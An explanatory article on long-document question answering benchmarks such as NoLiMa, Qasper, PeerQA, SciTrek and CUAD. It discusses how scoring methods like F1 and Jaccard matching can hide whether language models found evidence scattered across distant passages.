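# Long-document question answering benchmarks and whether language models find evidence scattered across distant passages

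## What a long-document question answering benchmark measures

A long-document question answering benchmark is a set of long texts with questions about them and reference answers. Researchers give a language model a text and a question, compare its answer with the reference answer, and average the results over many questions. The texts may be scientific papers, contracts, novels or company reports. Many questions need only one sentence from the text, while others need several sentences many pages apart. It is hard to tell whether a model that answers one of the latter correctly found all of those sentences, although a correct answer ought to mean that it did.

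Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, give the example of using New York City's Wikipedia entry to answer whether the city's mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy hit. The entry covers the election and the storm in different places, so a reader has to find both and compare the dates. This is a multi-hop question, which a reader can answer only by combining two or more pieces of evidence. Evidence here means the passages of a document that together support the answer, and gold evidence means the passages that a benchmark's annotators marked as correct.

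A model can go wrong on the mayor question at four points. The first is taking in the text. Language models read in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and each model has a context window, the most tokens it can take in at once. If the entry is longer than the window, somebody has to shorten it and may cut the part about the storm. This mattered a lot for the first models of the current type, which took in a few hundred tokens. It matters much less now because the leading models accept up to a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, according to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026).

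Next, the model has to find each passage, and it may find the one about the storm but miss the one about the election. Then it has to combine them, and it can still put the events in the wrong order after finding both dates. Finally, it has to word the answer in a way the scoring method accepts. A failure at any of these steps can result in the same score of zero.

A correct answer is also ambiguous, because a model can give one without reading the document. The mayor question has only two possible answers, so guessing gets it right half the time. Information about New York's mayors is also widely available, so a model may have learned the answer through contamination, meaning that its training data included the document or writing about it.

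### Full document, retrieval, gold evidence

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing what the model receives. In the full-document setting, the model gets the whole document without being told where the evidence is. In the retrieval setting, a search step picks passages, usually those closest in meaning to the question, and the model reads only those. In the gold-evidence setting, the model gets only the gold evidence, so it can fail only in its reasoning, or in its wording if the scoring is strict.

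Suppose a model scores 85% with the gold evidence, 60% with the full document and 50% with retrieval. The 15 points it loses with the gold evidence come from reasoning, wording or mistakes in the reference answers. The 25-point drop from gold evidence to full document comes from having to find the evidence in a long text. The 35-point drop from gold evidence to retrieval comes from the search step, which missed some passages and brought in irrelevant ones. The 10-point gap between full document and retrieval shows only which method works better for this model and these questions, and both could still be missing evidence often.

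These subtractions are less precise than they look. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, cite 2025 work by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell as the input grew, even with perfect retrieval. So some of those 25 points may reflect worse reasoning over longer inputs rather than missed passages.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared two settings close to the first two described here. Their questions concern news articles, and each needs two to four facts from different articles. In the long-text version, the model received all the articles it needed plus 20 irrelevant ones, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the retrieval version, the researchers split 609 articles into 256-token chunks, and a search step gave the model the ten best chunks. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly with the long text and 60% with retrieval. Claude Sonnet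 4.5 scored 82% and 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash 78% and 44%.

The comparison favours the long text, since the right articles were guaranteed to be there, and it uses only 50 questions. The researchers got stronger evidence by testing the search step alone on all 2,255 answerable questions. The ten chunks contained at least one gold fact for 82% of the questions, but every gold fact for only 19%. Similarity search often finds something relevant but misses the full set, because the second fact may look nothing like the question.

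The ten chunks contained all the gold facts for only 28% of the 50 test questions, but GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly. It therefore answered at least 32% of them correctly without the complete gold evidence. It may have guessed or drawn on its training data, or another article may have contained the missing fact. The answer score alone would not have shown that any evidence was missing.

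Passing on 200 chunks instead of ten raised complete coverage to 90% of the questions, but GPT-5 scored 76%, below its 86% with the long text. With 50 questions, that gap is five answers, which is too small to support a strong conclusion.

### F1, and what it does to a missing passage

For short written answers and for lists of evidence, a common score is F1: the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the output is right) and recall (how much of what is right was output). With P for precision and R for recall,

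F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Suppose the reference answer to the mayor question is "after Hurricane Sandy struck" and the model writes "before Hurricane Sandy". The two answers share two words, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57, even though the model has the timing backwards. A model that wrote "afterwards" would be correct but score zero, because it shares no word with the reference. Researchers can reduce this problem by accepting several reference answers, using multiple choice, or having another model judge the meaning, though that model can be wrong.

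Evidence is also scored with F1, but the score can mislead in a different way. Suppose the gold evidence is paragraphs 3, 17 and 40, and the model returns 3 and 17. Both are correct, so precision is 1. The model found two of the three, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. Despite this fairly high score, the model may give a confident but wrong answer if paragraph 40 contains an exception that reverses the answer.

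A second model returns all three gold paragraphs and two irrelevant ones, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.75. It ranks below the first model even though it returned everything required to answer and the first model did not.

Averaging evidence F1 across questions further obscures how often a model finds all the evidence. A mean of 0.80 could come from a model that finds all the evidence for 80% of questions and none for the rest, or from one that misses one of three evidence paragraphs on every question. For multi-hop questions, the relevant measure is the share with complete evidence, which can't be determined from mean F1.

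To measure whether models found all the evidence, Banerjee and colleagues asked each model to cite the lines behind its answer, and gave credit only if the answer was right and the citations included every gold line. On the long news texts, GPT-5's score fell from 86% to 28% under this rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 8%. A model may use a line without citing it, so the 8% is better read as a lower bound on how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly using all the evidence than as an estimate.

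### Needle tests

The easiest way to check whether a model can find something in a long text is a needle test, which plants a fact in a long unrelated text and asks the model to report it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a 2026 study of how models look things up, uses a typical version. It inserts "The secret passphrase is CODE" into public-domain books, with five random characters in place of CODE, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and then asks the model for the secret passphrase.

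The design requires no annotation and works with text of any length, and because the code is random, no model can have memorised it. If a model fails the test, it clearly has trouble finding information in long text.

Passing this test doesn't show that a model can answer harder questions about long documents. The researchers planted the passphrase, and it stands out more in a Victorian novel than a subordinate clause does in a contract. The question repeats the words "secret passphrase", so the model can find the answer by matching words. There is also only one fact to find, so the model doesn't need to combine information. In 2025 Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even though models at the time were getting near-perfect scores on the standard needle test.

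Researchers have tried to make the test harder. RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, includes versions with several needles and tasks such as picking out the most common words in the input. Its best-known finding, as Qin and colleagues summarize it, is that the input length most models of the time could handle rarely exceeded half of what their makers claimed.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is the more telling experiment because it removes most of the words that a question shares with its needle, the sentence the model has to find. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki, but nothing in the wording links the two sentences. In a harder version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires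 knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. By the researchers' count, about 7% of a question's words appear in its needle, compared with about 90% in the plain needle test.

They wrote 58 pairs of question and needle and built the surrounding text from short snippets of ten books, shuffled so that a model couldn't rely on its memory of the plot. They also removed sentences that could mislead the model or offer another answer. They placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five texts, which makes 7,540 tests at each length. To check that the questions themselves were easy, they first tested every model on texts of up to 1,000 tokens.

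Most of the 12 models did well on short texts but much worse on longer ones. All had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, yet at 32,000 tokens ten of the 12 scored half or less of their short-text result. GPT-4o held up best but still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 97.3% to 42.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.6% to 29.8%. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, also did worse on longer texts. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 dropped from 99.9% to 31.1%.

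What pins the blame on the missing words is a follow-up in which Modarressi and colleagues put some of them back. With Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens:

| Question type | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two steps of association, no shared words | 25.9% |
| One step of association, no shared words | 56.2% |
| Two steps, with four names to choose from | 87.2% |
| One step, with four names to choose from | 93.1% |
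| Question repeats the needle's keyword | 98.5% |

The names give the model something to search for, and its score rises from 26% to 87%. Part of that gain comes from multiple choice being easier, since a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, but guessing can't explain all of it. Evidently the model could make the inference but had trouble finding the sentence to base it on.

All of those models are now old, and newer ones do far better on needle tests. Google and OpenAI have mostly reported results on MRCR, a harder variant in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight near-identical requests in a long conversation. Gemini 3 scored 26.3% at a million tokens, according to VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3*. By July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash had reached 54.0% at that length, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement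 reported scores of 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% from there up to a million. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-running problem. The two companies run their own versions of the test, so their scores aren't exactly comparable, but they clearly show improvement.

That seems fair for finding one marked item among look-alikes, but it doesn't carry over to tasks where the model must combine many items. GraphWalks fills the input with a network's connections and asks which points a search from a given start would reach, so the model has to follow links across the whole text. In Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra gets an F1 of 71.8% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, though it had nearly solved the eight-needle test at these lengths. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 66.8%, and Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon gets 96.2%.

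Labs may be losing all interest in needle tests. GraphWalks is the only long-context entry in Google's table, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a single long-context test, ProgramBench, which is not a needle test.

None of the three companies reports NoLiMa in these documents, so there is no current figure for their best models. The closest results come from Banerjee and colleagues, who tested somewhat older models on an adapted version with texts of up to a million characters, well over 32,000 tokens. They added a second needle, so that one sentence states that a character is vegan, another states that brandade is a fish dish, and the question is who cannot eat brandade. Gemini 3 Flash cited each needle more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first 64.6% of the time and the second 21.4%. The low second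 figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed the sentence, because it could answer without it if its training data covered brandade. The missing citations of the first needle are harder to explain, because only that sentence identifies the character as vegan.

### Scope and dispersion

NoLiMa makes one passage hard to find, the mayor question needs two passages that are each easy to spot, and a question about the theme of a novel may need half the book. Goldman and colleagues objected that calling all such tasks "long-context" because the input is long hides most of what makes them difficult. They proposed two terms to replace the label, scope for how much information a question needs and dispersion for how hard that information is to find in the text.

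Their New York examples show that scope and dispersion can vary independently. Finding the city's population takes one small, obvious snippet, so both are low. Counting the syllables in the entry takes every word of it, so scope is at its maximum, but dispersion stays low because there is nothing to search for. The mayor question has small scope but higher dispersion. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage raises both, because the relevant facts are many and mixed in with everything else. When Goldman and colleagues sorted the existing benchmarks this way, they found very few that were high on both, though they acknowledged that the sorting was largely a matter of judgement.

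Other researchers have adopted the terms "scope" and "dispersion". *CRAwLeR*, a 2026 dataset for retrieving legal texts that refer to one another, describes itself as low in scope and high in dispersion, meaning that there is little information to find and it is scattered.

Goldman and colleagues used "dispersion" to mean how hard information is to find, which depends on distance but also on whether the wording obscures the information and whether the document states it only once. Qin and colleagues narrowed the definitions of scope and dispersion so that they could measure them. They defined scope as the share of the document that the evidence takes up, and dispersion as how widely the evidence is spread over the document. This narrower sense of dispersion is easier to apply, but it leaves out the sources of difficulty other than distance. A NoLiMa needle is a single continuous span of text,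 so its measured dispersion is zero, but models that found almost everything else in 2025 could not find it.

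## Qasper: questions about full scientific papers

Unlike NoLiMa, whose needles researchers wrote to be hard to find, Qasper has no planted text. It consists of 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers, and the evidence for an answer comes from the paper's original text and can appear anywhere in it. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, used papers on natural language processing (NLP) because they could recruit people who read such papers regularly.

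In one Qasper example, the question is about a paper's baselines, the simpler methods that a new method has to beat. To say what the baselines do, a reader needs both of two facts from different sections: the dataset comes with "context documents" already ranked, and the baselines select from those documents.

### Who wrote the questions and who answered them

Twenty-five people wrote the questions. Each searched a collection of 18,000 papers for a topic of interest, or took a paper at random, and saw only the title and abstract. They wrote as many questions as they liked, as long as the abstract didn't answer them and the rest of the paper probably would.

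A separate group of 51 people, who had to pass a qualifying test, wrote the answers using the full paper. For each question, they first decided whether the paper answered it. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contained the answer. Then they wrote a short answer and recorded its type. About half of the answers are extractive (copied from the evidence), a quarter are abstractive (written in the annotator's own words), 14% are "yes" or "no", and 10% are "unanswerable".

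Keeping the two groups apart matters because people who write a question while looking at the answer tend to borrow the passage's words. A model can then find the passage by matching words, as in a plain needle test. Qasper's question writers had never seen the passage and couldn't know whether the paper contained an answer, so a model must also handle questions that the paper may not answer.

Some evidence suggests that this worked. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) found that a keyword search ranked a gold passage first for only 22.7% of the questions. But they searched all the papers at once, so some of the misses probably come from questions that fit many papers equally well. Dasigi and colleagues sorted 200 questions by hand and found that a third, such as "What datasets do they use?", would have suited most papers in the field.

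If several paragraphs could serve as evidence, Qasper's answerers had to prefer those that answered the question adequately, and after that those that came earlier. Because the same result may appear in a paper's introduction, experiments and conclusion, this rule skews the recorded evidence positions towards the front.

The rule can also distort the distance between pieces of evidence. Suppose an answer requires two facts, one that appears in paragraphs 5 and 40 and another that appears only in paragraph 42. The annotator records 5 and 42, although a reader could find both facts within a span of three paragraphs. A model that cites 40 and 42 loses points even though it has all the evidence it needs.

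The skew of evidence towards the start of papers can't be extreme. No commonly named section, such as the introduction, contained a majority of the evidence, and always picking a paper's first paragraph gives an evidence F1 of 0.3 out of 100.

Abstracts cause a similar scoring problem, because Qasper's gold evidence never includes them. In an early version of an experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, about 44% of the models' citations pointed to a title or an abstract. An abstract may well paraphrase the answer, but citing one could only lower the score, so the researchers changed the instructions to forbid citing abstracts.

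### Several paragraphs, not necessarily distant ones

Dasigi and colleagues found that 55.5% of the answers with text-only evidence cite more than one paragraph. Kuehlkamp and colleagues counted again in 2026 and got 43.9%, with an average of 2.10 passages per question.

The 2021 figure is a share of answers, while the 2026 figure is a share of questions, each of which can have up to six answers from different annotators. The 2021 figure excludes unanswerable questions and any answer that relies on a table or figure. For the 2026 figure, Kuehlkamp and colleagues dropped unanswerable questions, those without evidence and what they call numeric-only items, which left 4,303 questions about 1,508 papers. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026), a study of search methods, used 951 questions with 2,245 evidence paragraphs, or about 2.4 per question. On all three counts, a typical question needs only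 a couple of paragraphs, and roughly half need just one.

These counts don't measure the distance between paragraphs, so evidence from two neighbouring paragraphs counts the same as evidence from two paragraphs at opposite ends of the paper. The 55.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these answers whose evidence is scattered, and the true share could be much lower.

### How far to trust the reference answers

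Annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a paper answered a question, but were less reliable about what the answer was. Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions with several answers each and judged 75.8% of the answers correct. At least one answer was correct for 98% of these questions, so the researchers gave nearly every test question several reference answers and scored each model's answer against the closest one.

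This keeps a correct answer from losing points because of a wrong reference, but it also gives full credit to a model that repeats an annotator's mistake. The same rule applies to evidence. If one annotator marked a single paragraph and another marked three, a model that returns only the single paragraph gets a perfect score, even though the other two may have been necessary.

### What models managed in 2021

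The main model in the original experiments was the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED), which could read 16,000 tokens. That was enough to fit 99% of the papers in full, so almost none of its failures were due to a short context window.

LED scored 22.5 out of 100 on Answer-F1, which measures word overlap with the best-matching reference answer, when given only the question, and 32.8 when given the full text. People scored about 61. Nearly all of LED's question-only score comes from questions where guessing works. Without the paper, it scored 66.4 on yes/no questions and 66.7 on unanswerable ones, but only 5.9 on extractive ones.

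The full text raised the extractive score to 31.0, but the score on unanswerable questions fell to 26.2 because a model given the paper tended to produce an answer anyway. The ten-point rise in the average therefore understates how much the full text helped LED on answerable questions.

The human score is a lower bound on human performance. Dasigi and colleagues calculated it by comparing one annotator's answer with the other annotators' answers, so people had fewer reference answers to match than the models did. The annotators were also practitioners, and an expert on the paper's topic would probably do better.

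On Evidence-F1, a larger version of LED scored 39.4 and people scored 71.6, so LED clearly missed a lot of evidence or selected a lot of irrelevant text. This hurt its answers, which were better when LED was given the gold evidence instead of the full text. Its score rose from 31.0 to 54.2 on extractive questions and from 15.8 to 25.0 on abstractive questions. These scores are compared by answer type because the overall averages with and without gold evidence cover different questions. Dasigi and colleagues gave no separate gold-evidence scores for yes/no and unanswerable questions, since an empty set of evidence largely gives those answers away.

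So finding the evidence was the larger problem for extractive questions. This is supported by UnifiedQA, which had stronger training but a context window too short for a whole paper. Given the gold evidence, it scored 67.2 on extractive questions, above the human score of 58.9. Some of the gain from gold evidence may come from the shorter input rather than from having the right passages. On abstractive questions, even UnifiedQA scored only 28.9, so something other than missing passages kept the score low.

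Dasigi and colleagues also read 67 test answers that had scored below 10. Four of them were correct. About a third of the wrong answers to extractive and abstractive questions were "unanswerable" when the paper contained an answer, and only 7% were wrong because they were incomplete. The 7% figure doesn't show that models rarely missed part of the evidence, because an answer that lists half of the right items usually scores well above 10 and so would have been left out of the sample.

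A year later, McDonald, Tsan and colleagues (2022), in *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, beat LED by giving UnifiedQA only the passage that a search step ranked highest. Their system scored 40.2, while a retrained LED given the full text scored 33.0, with unanswerable questions excluded for both. UnifiedQA is also a better reader than LED, so the comparison doesn't prove that retrieval was the better method. It does show that a system could reach a respectable average score by reading one passage per question, even though more than half of the text-based answers cite several paragraphs.

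### Where current models stand

The most useful recent result is from *ScholarStack* (2026), in which researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy ran the company's Qwen3.8-Max on 1,428 Qasper questions. Given the full text, the model reached an Answer-F1 of 61.5, slightly above the human score of 60.9. The inputs averaged 5,400 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window, so even evidence from opposite ends of a Qasper paper is close together by current standards.

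The scores by answer type look much less like a tie:

| Answer type | LED, question only (2021) | LED, full text (2021) | LED, gold evidence (2021) | Qwen3.8-Max, full text (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 5.9 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 58.9 |
| Abstractive | 7.4 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 39.7 |
| Yes/no | 66.4 | 70.3 | – | 69.5 | 79.0 |
| Unanswerable | 66.7 | 26.2 | – | 92.0 | 69.4 |

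The 2021 experiments left out questions that depend on tables or figures, so the columns don't cover exactly the same questions. Still, Qwen3.8-Max is far better than LED on extractive and unanswerable questions. It is no better on yes/no questions, where it scores only three points more than LED did when it wasn't given the paper.

A model as strong as Qwen3.8-Max should benefit more from reading the paper, so the small gain probably reflects how answers are scored. Banerjee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tend to elaborate on yes-or-no answers, which word-overlap scoring penalises. A correct "yes" followed by three more words scores 40. Qwen3.8-Max may do the same.

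The scores for abstractive answers raise a similar suspicion. LED and UnifiedQA, both given the gold evidence, and Qwen3.8-Max, given the whole paper, all score between 25 and 29, although Qwen3.8-Max is far better at reading comprehension. Human answers score only 39.7 when compared with one another.

Evidence-F1 is the more relevant score for finding evidence. With the full text, Qwen3.8-Max scored 60.2, well above LED's 39.4 but still 11 points below people. Some of the gap with people may come from the conventions about earlier paragraphs and abstracts, which the annotators knew. The rest could come from evidence the model missed or extra paragraphs it cited, but the average doesn't separate these causes.

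With retrieval, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.1 for both answers and evidence. Its score fell most on extractive questions, from 66.0 to 57.9. For single papers this short, retrieval uses fewer tokens but lowers accuracy.

Contamination may also explain high scores, since the papers, questions and answers have all been openly available since at least 2021. *ScholarStack* doesn't report a test with only the question and paper title, which would show how much the model can answer from memory. No full-text Qasper scores were found for the newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the 61.5 is the closest thing to a current figure.

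### Hiding the paper among others

Banerjee and colleagues made the task harder by placing each paper among ten other Qasper papers. With eleven papers in the input, a question like "What evaluation metrics were used?" doesn't identify which paper it is about, so they added the first author's surname or two or three words from the title to each question. They tested five models on 50 questions, 38 of which had an answer in the paper. They used GPT-5 to grade the answers by meaning, which avoids the problem with scoring by word overlap.

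On the 38 answerable questions, the five models scored between 59 and 70 out of 100 with the full text of all eleven papers in the input, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. With only the three passages that a search step ranked highest from those papers, the models scored between 51 and 57, even with the better of two layouts.

Averaged over all 50 questions, the two settings looked roughly tied because missed evidence can produce a correct score. When the search step missed the right passage, the model saw only irrelevant text and sensibly answered "unanswerable". In the simpler retrieval layout, models gave this answer to 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. On the 12 questions that really were unanswerable, it received full marks. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake with the full papers, recognising only one of the 12 as unanswerable.

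Evidence-F1 was also misleading here. It ranged from 35 to 51 with the full papers and from 54 to 67 with three passages in the simpler layout. The higher scores don't mean that retrieval found more of the evidence, because a model that sees three passages has few opportunities to cite a wrong one. Its precision is high even if those passages omit half of the gold evidence.

These samples are small, and a five-point difference on 38 questions is about two answers. But Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test on 200 questions with three open-weight models, and giving the models full papers again beat retrieval on the answerable questions, by 7 to 24 points.

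The task becomes nearly impossible when models aren't told which paper a question is about. *EGT-KG* (2026) tested this with 1,005 Qasper questions and a search step that had to look through 281 papers. The study focused on small models, and the average Answer-F1 of the five it tested was 13.3 from the question alone and 15.9 with retrieval. A better search method raised the average only to 16.8. Low scores in this setting mostly reflect questions that nobody could match to a paper, because the question writers assumed the reader already had it open.

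### Questions from peer reviewers

Qasper's question writers knew only the abstract, which kept them from copying the paper's wording but also made many of their questions generic. For *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) took questions from peer reviewers, who had studied the papers closely. The researchers extracted 17,910 questions from published reviews, used a language model to rewrite them so that they made sense on their own, and filtered them by hand. Then they asked the papers' authors to mark the evidence and write answers. Very few of the questions were answered, and the finished set has 579 questions on 208 papers, mostly in machine learning and NLP with some in geoscience and public health.

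PeerQA's papers average about 12,000 tokens, roughly twice the input in the Qwen3.8-Max test on Qasper. PeerQA also comes closer to measuring the distance between pieces of evidence, because Baumgärtner and colleagues checked whether the evidence sentences were consecutive. For 30% of the questions, they were not. This is still a loose measure, since evidence counts as non-consecutive even if it skips only one sentence.

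Some questions may also be easier because of how they arose. Reviewers asked them about the submitted version, but the authors marked evidence in the final one. An author may well have added a paragraph to answer a reviewer's question, which would put the evidence in one place and in words close to the question.

Qwen3.8-Max is the most recent model with a PeerQA result. Given the full text, it was right 72% of the time about whether the paper answered the question. Its written answers scored 15.5 out of 100 against the authors' answers on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap. An earlier model that received the human-marked evidence scored 15.0. A score that changes so little when a model is given the evidence is a poor measure of whether a model found it. The authors' answers also vary a lot in length and detail, as Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge, and word-overlap measures handle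 that variation badly.

The Alibaba researchers also tested questions from MDAQA, each of which concerns at least two papers. GPT-6 Astra graded the answers. The model scored 1.11 out of 4 for correctness when given the full papers, and 3.89 when given statements that the researchers' own system had extracted from them. The full papers came to only about 21,000 tokens per question, so length alone probably doesn't explain the low score. The prompt, or the material GPT-6 Astra checked the answers against, may have contributed.

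### SciTrek: counting across many papers

Qasper and PeerQA depend on people to mark evidence, and people can overlook some of it. *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking only about the titles, authors and references of scientific articles, which a database can hold. One question asks for the highest number of authors on any article in the input. Another asks how many articles are cited by others in the collection but cite none of them.

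The researchers gathered 662 articles from eight subjects and joined them into collections of about 64,000, 128,000, 512,000 and one million tokens. The shortest collections contain about four articles and the longest about 46. They built a database for each collection and generated the correct answers automatically by running queries in SQL, a standard database language. A language model then turned each query into an English question. To check the wording, they had the model translate the question back into SQL and kept it only if both queries gave the same result. The test set has 2,121 questions.

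Qin and colleagues find that SciTrek's evidence is broad and highly dispersed compared with that of other benchmarks. The evidence is easy to recognise because author lists usually appear at the top of an article and references at the end. The hard part is going through every article and keeping track of what each one contains.

At least for some questions, a correct answer is therefore better evidence than in Qasper that the model found all the relevant passages. To calculate the total number of authors across all articles, a model has to find every author list, and missing one gives the wrong total unless another error cancels it. The question about the highest number is a weaker test, because a model that happens to find the article with ten authors can answer correctly without the other lists. Memory helps little with either question, since the answer depends on which articles Li and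 colleagues put together.

SciTrek also has its own version of the gold-evidence setting. Li and colleagues gave models the database tables, about 2,000 tokens on average, in place of the articles. The scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly:

| Model | Articles, 64,000 tokens | Articles, 128,000 tokens | Tables for the 128,000-token collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.0 | 46.5 | 87.8 |
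| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 53.3 | 42.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7 | 26.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 53.8 |

The three reasoning models could do most of the counting and comparing when they were given the facts in tables, but they scored more than 40 points lower when they had to collect the facts from the articles. GPT-4.1, which answered without intermediate steps, had trouble with the counting and comparing as well as the collecting. At a million tokens, it answered 16.1% of the questions correctly from the tables and 2.5% from the articles.

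Another experiment confirms that the loss occurs when the model extracts data from the articles. Li and colleagues had a model translate each question into SQL and run the query. This gave the right answer 89.4% of the time on the correct tables for the 128,000-token collections, but 35.3% of the time on tables that the same model had extracted from the articles.

Mismatches between the database and the papers' text may explain some of the gap. The database entries came largely from Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, while the models read text converted from PDF files. Li and colleagues corrected mismatches by hand where they found them. They also had people answer 120 of the questions, and the database answer matched the majority answer 83% of the time. But these people worked from the tables, so the check can't detect a table that disagrees with the article. Such errors seem most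 likely in reference counts, which were among the topics where models did worst.

Exact matching causes a few more failures. Among 60 questions that every model got wrong, Li and colleagues found answers in the wrong format, such as a list of authors when the question asked for the numbers of authors. They also found that some reasoning models planned the calculation correctly but used invented counts, which looks more like a failure to read the evidence than to reason.

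All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and no SciTrek scores for current leading models have turned up. Training a small Qwen model on a separate set of SciTrek questions raised its score from 2.5% to 32.9% on collections of up to 128,000 tokens. It also raised the model's score on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about many kinds of long texts, from 35.4% to 45.1%, so the model had learned something more general than SciTrek's question templates.

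## CUAD: finding every relevant clause in a commercial contract

Annotators for the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) marked every relevant clause in a contract, so a model loses credit for each one it misses. Qasper's annotators, by contrast, had to choose among paragraphs when several in a paper could support an answer.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) based *CUAD* on the first stage of contract review, in which lawyers search a contract for the few clauses that matter to a client. They worked with the Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, to choose 41 categories of clause. Some cover basic facts, such as the parties, dates and governing law. Others restrict what a company may do, such as a promise not to compete, or could cost it money, such as uncapped liability. For each contract and category, the model must mark every relevant clause, or nothing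 if there is none.

The dataset has 13,101 labelled clauses from 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The contracts average about 18 pages, but some have over 100. Labelled clauses make up about 10% of a contract. Each category averages about 0.25%, or roughly two lines of text in an 18-page contract.

Many questions have more than one gold clause. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) counted 2,643 gold spans for 1,244 questions in the 102 test contracts, an average of 2.1 spans per question. The other 2,938 questions have no answer because the contract has no clause of that kind. Some of the spans are just company names, and the average doesn't show how far apart a question's spans are.

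### How the clauses were labelled

Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, following more than 100 pages of rules. They read each contract and marked the clauses, then ran keyword searches for any they had missed. They then compared all the clauses in each category to spot mistakes, and experienced lawyers reviewed the results. Three additional annotators checked each label. The researchers estimate that this work was worth more than $2 million.

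Checking existing labels can't reveal a clause that nobody labelled, so the team also used contract-review software to suggest additions. They added the correct suggestions and repeated the process until nearly all the remaining suggestions were wrong. This step matters a lot because the benchmark tests whether a model finds every relevant clause, and a model that finds one missing from the gold evidence gets marked down.

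### Jaccard matching, and precision at 80% recall

A model rarely marks exactly the same words as a lawyer, so Hendrycks and colleagues needed a rule for what counts as a match. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that two passages share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. With A for the words in the labelled clause and B for those in the model's passage,

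J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

Suppose the labelled clause is "Supplier's liability shall not exceed $1,000,000, except for breach of confidentiality", which has 11 different words. A model that marks only the six words before "except" scores 6/11, or 0.55, and gets full credit even though it left out the exception. A second model marks the whole clause and the next sentence, which adds 12 new words. It scores 11/23, or 0.48, and gets no credit, even though the passage it marked contains everything the lawyer needs.

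The models in the original experiments gave each marked passage a confidence score. Lowering the confidence threshold makes a model mark more passages, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. To compare models at the same recall, Hendrycks and colleagues lowered each model's threshold until it had found 80% of the gold clauses, and then measured precision.

The best model in 2021 had a precision of 44% at this point. An average contract has about 26 labelled clauses, so a lawyer would have to read about 47 marked passages to see 21 of them. That is roughly three pages of text if the irrelevant passages are as long as the relevant ones, much less than 18 pages, but the lawyer would miss the other five clauses and not know where they were. Anyone who needs to be sure that a contract contains no uncapped liability would still have to read all of it.

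A reviewer may have to read more passages than precision suggests, because CUAD's scoring counts a gold clause once even if several overlapping passages match it. Tekin measured this reading load for an older public model, using a separate confidence threshold for each category. The model found 82% of the gold clauses but returned about 300 passages per contract, nearly two thirds of them for categories that the contract didn't contain.

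A model with an overall recall of 80% can also fail completely in a rare category. Only one test contract has clauses about source code escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a program's code. Tekin's model missed all five of these clauses, which lowered its overall recall by only 0.2 points.

### The 2021 results

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ten models on 80% of the contracts and tested them on the rest. At 80% recall, precision was 8.2% for BERT-base, a 2018 model, and 44.0% for DeBERTa-xlarge, the newest. At 90% recall, DeBERTa-xlarge's precision fell to 17.8%, and the other nine models scored zero.

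None of these models could process a whole contract at once, so they read it in short stretches through a sliding window. This was probably less of a limitation than it sounds, because a reader can usually recognise a governing-law clause without seeing the rest of the contract. The larger problem was that more than 99% of the windows contained nothing relevant. Models trained on all the windows equally learned to mark nothing, so the researchers had to give the empty ones less weight.

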